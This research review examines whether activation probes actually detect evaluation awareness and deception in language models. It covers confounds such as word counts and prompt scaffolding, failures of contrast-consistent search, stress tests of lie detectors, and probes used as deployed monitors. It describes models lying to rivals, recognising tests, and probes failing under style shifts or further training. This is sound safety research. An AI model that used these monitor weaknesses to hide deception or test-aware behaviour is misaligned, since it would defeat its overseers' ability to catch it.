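The most serious problem is that vocabulary alone is enough to classify the 400 test items almost perfectly as testing or deployment. The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël trained a classifier on only the counts of 725 words and evaluated it on held-out items. Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.515 after shuffling the labels. Words such as "choice", "would" and "say" indicated testing, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated deployment. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, so the baselines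 that Nguyen and colleagues used were far too weak to expose the problem.

Word counts also separated the harmful and harmless prompts that researchers use to compute refusal directions, with an AUROC of 0.993. A high AUROC on either dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model represents evaluation or harm.

The word-count classifier outperformed the probes, but the comparison was unfair because the classifier learned from labeled items of the same kind and the probes did not. Noël therefore built a baseline similar to control tasks. It uses the same contrastive pairs as Manek but randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference, as *SteerCheck* does. Across four Qwen2.5 models and the two prompt formats in Manek's code, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The probes clearly beat this baseline on one model with one format and on two other models with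 the second, but on no model with both.

The flipped directions probably keep little of the real effect, since a single pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. The answer letters may explain the high baseline instead. Balancing the letters cancels the difference between A and B, but random sign flips upset this balance, so the flipped directions may partly detect answer letters, which multiple-choice items contain and user requests usually don't.

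Even a direction unrelated to the pairs can separate testing items from deployment items. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' average activations, and let S be the total variance of the activations over all d coordinates. Along a random direction, the squared separation averages |δ|²/d and the variance averages S/d. The d cancels in the ratio, so the expected AUROC depends only on |δ|²/S. If |δ| is a quarter of √S, a typical random direction has an AUROC of about 0.57. Noël measured 0.599 on average at a single layer, and choosing the best of several dozen layers raises the score further.

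Word counts also weaken the evidence from Nayan and colleagues' test on reworded items. They trained probes on the original items and tested them on rewritten versions of other items. The AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even where the rewriting made a model's answers much worse. They conclude that the model's representation of evaluation persists when the wording changes. But the rewrites preserve each item's meaning, so a question about a hypothetical choice and a request for a lecture still differ in subject. A word-count classifier trained on the original items and tested on the rewrites would show how much of the 0.98 requires a language model.

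### What remains of the scaling claims

The reported increase in probe scores with model size remained after the one correction that Noël could apply. Taking the best score from many layers inflates every score, and it could inflate larger models' scores more because they usually have more layers. Subtracting the estimated inflation reduced the correlation between score and size in Chaudhary and colleagues' data only from 0.600 to 0.561. The inflation made up about 30% of a typical score but hardly grew with size.

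This correction doesn't address the wrapper or the words in the test items. Applying the sign-flip baseline would require running all 15 models again, including one with 70 billion parameters. The correlation is still a real pattern in the scores, but nobody has shown that the scores measure awareness. Noël also found that two of the score files released with the earlier studies appear to have layers and items swapped, and that the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement is right.

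Manek's claim about depth held up less well. When Noël resampled the items, the position of the best layer typically varied over 26% of the model's depth, and in one case over 83%. Several layers have nearly the same AUROC, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two studies to their choice of wrapper. The experiment shows that wrappers can produce trends in both directions, but they probably didn't cause this disagreement, because both studies used the same set of 203 contrastive pairs. Differences in models, templates or other pipeline choices are more likely causes.

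### Matched prompts and a label for each prompt

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses contrastive prompts that match much more closely. Its direction comes from 16 pairs, written by Hua and colleagues, that differ in statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer separated real user requests from items in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, better than a random direction. Matched pairs improve the direction, but the test prompts still came from different datasets, so a direction that responds to benchmark-like wording could also score well.

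They also checked whether the probe predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was below the highest value for random directions.

The main obstacle in all of these studies is that nobody knows which prompts a model has recognized as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answers to such prompts. They fine-tuned it on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning.

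How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, 94.3% when the system prompt announced an evaluation, and none when the prompt ruled one out. Without such a statement, it appears mostly with quiz-like formats. It appeared in 99.7% of answers on MMLU but rarely on safety tests, even where the original model often commented on a request's suspicious intent, so the label covers only one kind of recognition.

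The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model began to reason. They scored each dataset separately, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing the source:

| Test prompts | AUROC of the direction from the 16 pairs | AUROC of the best of ten probes |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user requests) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
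| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The 0.931 on BBH is weak evidence of success because the prompts in that dataset begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. On the other three datasets, the direction from the matched pairs did no better than guessing. The best probe, trained on reasoning that mentioned tests, did well on real user requests but not on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness. Two other methods of reading activations were also unreliable.

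The 16-pair direction worked much better for steering than as a probe. Adding it raised the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.2%. Heidari and colleagues similarly found that steering made models more likely to mention being tested, although the probe hardly predicted when they would. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at three layers and changed its behavior on three tasks, while random vectors reproduced none of the effects.

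A direction can influence behavior and still be a poor detector. Suppose that recognizing a test moves an activation by 1 unit along the direction, while unrelated content scatters activations along it with a standard deviation of 10 units. The AUROC is then only about 0.53, barely above chance. Steering can still change behavior because it can add 20 units to every activation, far more than the natural difference of 1 unit.

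### Activation controls in system cards

Developers report a new model's abilities and safety in a system card. According to Donnelly and colleagues, developers typically measure evaluation awareness in these reports by how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic has also used activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, describes an experiment in the Claude Mythos Preview system card in which Anthropic suppressed contrastive vectors for test awareness and for sensitivity to monitoring. The model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

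As with refusal directions, a common mean can't produce such changes in behavior. But a vector for test awareness may also encode caution, formality or the wording of the contrasting prompts, and suppressing any of these could make a model more compliant. Testing random vectors of equal length would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Testing vectors from several differently worded contrasts and from contrasts unrelated to testing would show whether the effect is specific to test awareness.

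One of the ten probes in Donnelly and colleagues' study used a contrast from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. This probe scored below chance on real user requests, and its median AUROC over the four datasets was close to 0.5. Anthropic designed the contrast for its own models, so it may work better on them, but testing that would require a Claude model with a comparable label for each prompt.

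## Deception and truth probes

As in research on evaluation awareness, the main obstacle in lie detection is that nobody has a correct label for each case. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true, which researchers can't look up. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels.

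### Contrast-consistent search

The method turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the last token's activation for each. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all questions:

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

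The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for two opposite answers. A probe could achieve this by assigning every answer a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

Unfortunately, the loss is also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every statement ending in "yes" and 0 to every statement ending in "no". Burns and colleagues prevent this by centering the two sets separately. Suppose the activations for one question are

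h₊ = m + e + tv and h₋ = m − e − tv,

where m is the common mean, e the effect of the ending and v the truth direction, and t is 1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. If both answers are equally common, the "yes" set has the mean m + e and the "no" set has the mean m − e. Subtracting each set's own mean leaves tv and −tv, so the ending disappears and the truth signal remains. Subtracting one mean from all the activations would leave the ending in place.

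Centering works only if the right answers are reasonably balanced. If "yes" were always right, the truth signal tv would be part of the mean, and centering would remove it along with the ending. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels, even though the method is supposed to work without them. They also used labels to decide which side of the direction means "true", although they describe a way to avoid this.

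The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Most of the performance seems to come from the paired statements and the centering, since using the direction in which the centered pairs differ most, without any consistency loss, gave 70.1%.

### Prominent features that are not knowledge

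Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, let g be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p₊ = g and p₋ = 1 − g makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training would find such a probe, so they tested this experimentally.

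In the first experiment, the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%. Depending on their random starting weights, many of the probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods also learned the random word.

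Both statements in a pair contain the same random word, so a constant contribution from the word would cancel when the two activations are subtracted. The probe must therefore use an interaction, a component that points one way for "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed" and the other way for the remaining combinations. This component averages zero within each separately centered set, so centering doesn't remove it.

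When a more realistic experiment inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not track Alice's beliefs either, because checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice would give the same result. In a third experiment, Alice's earlier answers showed that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the probes gave her wrong answer for new company texts, though the two simpler methods mostly did not.

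Later researchers have tried to make the method more robust. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that separate centering removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is the ending, but that the next may not be knowledge. If a researcher can identify the groups that share a distracting feature, centering each combination of ending and group separately would also remove the interaction between the feature and the ending. This correction would be less suitable when the distracting feature is an opinion that usually agrees with the truth, because it would then remove much of the truth signal.

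*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) adds a second kind of contrast. It pairs harmful statements with safe ones, often by inserting "not", and gives each statement both endings. A contradiction score rises when the probe gives the "yes" versions of both statements high probabilities, or both low ones. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88, for example, give a score of 0.77, while 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. The paper tests 16 models and includes a control that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened results in the models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that those probes depend on the meaning of "not" and not just on an extra word. But adding "not" to an offensive claim also reverses its social acceptability, so consistency under negation still doesn't show that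 a probe detects knowledge.

Training a probe on labels avoids the simplest of these failures. In all the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe trained on the correct answers worked well. But labels help only if they don't coincide with another feature that the probe could learn.

### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used deception probe with labels. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe the method:

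1. Instruct a model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, and insert the same true scientific fact as its response to both.
2. Record the activation at every token of the response except the last five.
3. Train a logistic regression on the individual tokens to predict which instruction the model received.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. This is good evidence of transfer, because the training data contained no lies. The response is the same true fact in both conditions, so the conditions differ only in what attention carries over from the instruction. The prompt scaffolding therefore matches the label exactly, and centering can't help. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves noted that the probe partly responds to whether a scenario is about deception, even if the response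 is honest.

Jayabahu tested how well such a probe could score when none of the responses could be a lie. Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no fact and averaged the activations of their tokens, again leaving out the last five. Probes still distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test prompts used new wordings and new scenarios, though those probes also had less training data. A high score on this task therefore shows only that the activations retain information about the instruction.

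How closely the instruction matches actual lying depends on how often the model obeys. If a model lies at rate a under the honest instruction and at rate b under the dishonest one, and both are equally common, the instruction label is right in a share

[(1 − a) + b] / 2

of cases. In Jayabahu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under one instruction and 68.8% under the other, which gives 78.5%. For Gemma 2 9B the share was 100%, so on those data nobody could tell a detector of lies from a detector of instructions. When Jayabahu looked only at prompts with the dishonest instruction, two probes ranked the model's actual lies inconsistently, with AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080.

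Probe performance also depends heavily on the system prompts used for training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in their scores to these prompts, far more than to the layer or the way of combining tokens. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved AUROC by 0.108, compared with only 0.032 for the best single probe. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

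### Falsehoods told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors track the facts or the persona the model is playing. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, a model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

In this first version, the system prompt reveals the label, since all the false answers come from prompts with a persona. For a second version, the researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. In a third test, the model had to follow a formatting rule, and the correct answer always broke the rule while the wrong answer obeyed it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

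| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Correct answers break a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
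| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions falls to about chance when both answers share a prompt, as expected if it mainly picks up the prompt text. The scores of the two probes trained on true and false replies or statements hardly change. Both still score far below chance in the last column, so they rank wrong answers that follow instructions as more truthful than correct answers that disobey them.

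Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row to avoid this. Its training data include questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so the true answer is not always the obedient one. They acknowledge that its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the persona test is more informative, though it may partly reflect tone. Even when both follow the same prompt, the true answers come from a neutral assistant and the false ones are written in a character's voice. True answers written in the character's voice would be a useful control.

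Whether the low persona scores count as failures depends on the purpose of the probe. The researchers define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant would consistently say, because such a statement can mislead a user regardless of why the model makes it. But it isn't obvious that a probe for intentional deception should flag a flat-earther persona that is sincere in character.

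Other confounds probably remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two other confound tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A probe can have correct labels for truth and still learn something else. In a game designed by Jayabahu, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite:

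| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | The two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Same |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | Opposite |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | Opposite |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. The labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are then identical, so training produces the same probe whichever one the researcher meant to detect. In conversations with rivals, the labels are opposites, so if this probe has an AUROC of A for truth, it has an AUROC of 1 − A for the prescribed answer.

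Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed at random so that a probe couldn't just learn the letter. At the last layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. New probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, so the AUROC of 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes.

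The new probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. They also needed labeled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have if they haven't caught it lying. Because the system prompt states the bit, the probes may have detected a stored copy of it.

To address the last problem, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe could read the bit from Gemma's activations only after layer 16, compared with layer 4 when the prompt stated it. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a copied token, but no model in this version of the game both answered allies correctly and lied to rivals reliably.

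Retraining a probe for each condition can be similarly misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. A single probe trained on one reference wording had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 across all of them. Probes retrained for each wording on honest conversations with allies ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which could be misread as some wordings removing the truth signal from the activations. Testing on additional honest conversations can't reveal this problem. For the wording with the largest gap, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986.

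### Sycophancy and lying in the same attention heads

If a representation of falsehood doesn't depend on one particular prompt, it should also appear under another. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two prompt templates. In the sycophancy template, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" The other template, which Pandey calls factual lying, asks whether a statement is true or false. For each template, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output changed between right and wrong answers. In 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two lists of top heads shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

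The template's constant contribution cancels in each of these contrasts, and the two tasks used different questions, so shared wording and names can't explain the overlap. However, the model doesn't lie in the second task, and in both templates it reads an answer that either fits a trivia question or doesn't. Heads that respond to any unexpected answer would therefore rank highly in both lists, even if they don't represent falsehood. Contrasting expected with unexpected words in sentences that are neither true nor false would test this.

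Some heads also respond strongly to almost any contrast. Pandey controlled for this with contrasts in sentiment and topic, which shared 4 to 7 times as many top heads as chance predicts, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks that involve correctness. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the 15 top heads were the same in both templates, but only five were shared when the second task no longer involved correctness. These well-chosen controls support the idea of a shared structure for judging whether an answer is right.

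Comparisons with sentiment and topic give much less support to Pandey's claim that instructed lying uses the same heads as sycophancy. The overlap between the two was 5.5 times chance in Gemma 2 2B and 7.0 times in Gemma 2 9B, no higher than for sentiment and topic. It was 10 to 26 times chance in five other models, but this ratio tends to grow with the number of heads, so each model needs its own control. The instructed-lying prompts also differ in more than honesty. One calls the model a dishonest assistant and gives it a wrong answer to assert, while the other calls it honest and gives it no answer.

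Pandey also switched off the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B, which raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. Switching off random heads with equally large output weights had a much smaller effect on the model's preference for agreeing. With the shared heads off, accuracy on true-or-false questions hardly changed (69% to 70%), so the model doesn't need these heads to recognize a false statement. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the shared heads instead lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

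Transfer between the templates is better evidence of a common representation. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on the other task in three models, but only 0.61 in the smallest. This supports the claim that models often detect an error even when they agree with it, but it doesn't show that they use one mechanism for every kind of lie.

### Does the model use the direction?

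A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. In Jayabahu's game, a direction identified the true bit perfectly, but adding it to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations made at most two of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

A 2026 proposal on an online forum would add a "necessity check" to the usual tests of a probe. Researchers normally check that a direction can detect a behavior, and that adding or subtracting it changes how often the behavior occurs. The proposed check removes the direction from each activation h:

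h′ = h − (h·u)u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. If the behavior continues unchanged, the model probably didn't depend on that direction.

The proposal comes with a small set of experiments on refusal and sycophancy in four model families. Removing a difference-of-means direction for refusal didn't reduce refusals in Gemma 2, while removing the direction from a logistic regression did. For sycophancy in Llama 3, the opposite was true. One suggested way to predict which direction will pass is to remove the largest source of variation within each class, recompute the difference of means and check whether its cosine with the original is at least 0.80. That threshold comes from the same few cases it was tested on, so it needs testing on other behaviors and models.

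The check is reasonable, but neither outcome is conclusive. A behavior may continue because later layers restore the missing information. If the behavior stops, the removal may have damaged something else, particularly if the common mean has a large component along u. Suppose that component is 10, and the two classes differ by only 1 along u. Removing the direction shifts every activation by about 10, far outside its normal range, to eliminate a difference of 1. Replacing the component with its average value,

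h′ = h − ((h − m)·u)u,

removes the same difference without the large shift. Researchers should also remove other directions of similar variance as a control.

### Probes as deployed monitors

A developer who only wants to catch deception may not care whether the model uses the direction or whether the probe detects the lie itself. A correlated cue is enough if it still accompanies deception after the model's release. For example, if a probe detects situations where deception is likely, the developer could use it to choose which conversations to review.

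This works better when the cue is rarer in honest responses. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, and the cue appears in 95 of those and in 1% of the honest ones. The monitor then flags 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones, which a second, more resource-intensive check could separate. If the developer releases the model in a storytelling app where 20% of honest responses contain the cue, false alarms rise to 19,980, even though the probe and the model haven't changed.

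A probe that relies on an instruction to deceive loses that cue when a model deceives without being told to, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. Jayabahu describes a 2025 study by Panfilov and colleagues that applied probes trained on instructed deception to models that deceived without instruction. The probes worked in one model but failed in another.

Probes can also fail when the writing style or the model itself changes. According to Jayabahu, Kumar found in 2026 that a change in writing style reduced the performance of probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and that training on varied styles restored almost perfect detection. Taufeeque and colleagues, also in 2026, tested probes after further reinforcement learning that did not target the probes. The probes still worked in the domain of that training, but in other domains their average AUROC fell to 0.376,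 with large differences between cases.

The best evidence from a deployed system concerns misuse rather than deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs generalized poorly from short to long inputs. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with the other changes tested, including multi-turn conversations and attackers who adapted to the monitor.

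Averaging token scores dilutes a few suspicious tokens in a long text. If 20 suspicious tokens each score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.2 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.002 in one of 10,000. Using the highest score avoids this dilution but gives a long text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text triggers the alarm 1% of the time at 100 tokens and 63% of the time at 10,000.

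Kramár and colleagues got the best accuracy with little compute by combining a probe with a language model prompted to classify the same input. Google used their findings when it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. This supports the argument that a probe can be useful without anyone knowing exactly what it detects, if developers test it on the kinds of input it will be used on. Deception probes are harder to test this way because developers often can't tell from a response whether the model is lying, whereas they can usually tell from a request whether it asks for a cyberattack.
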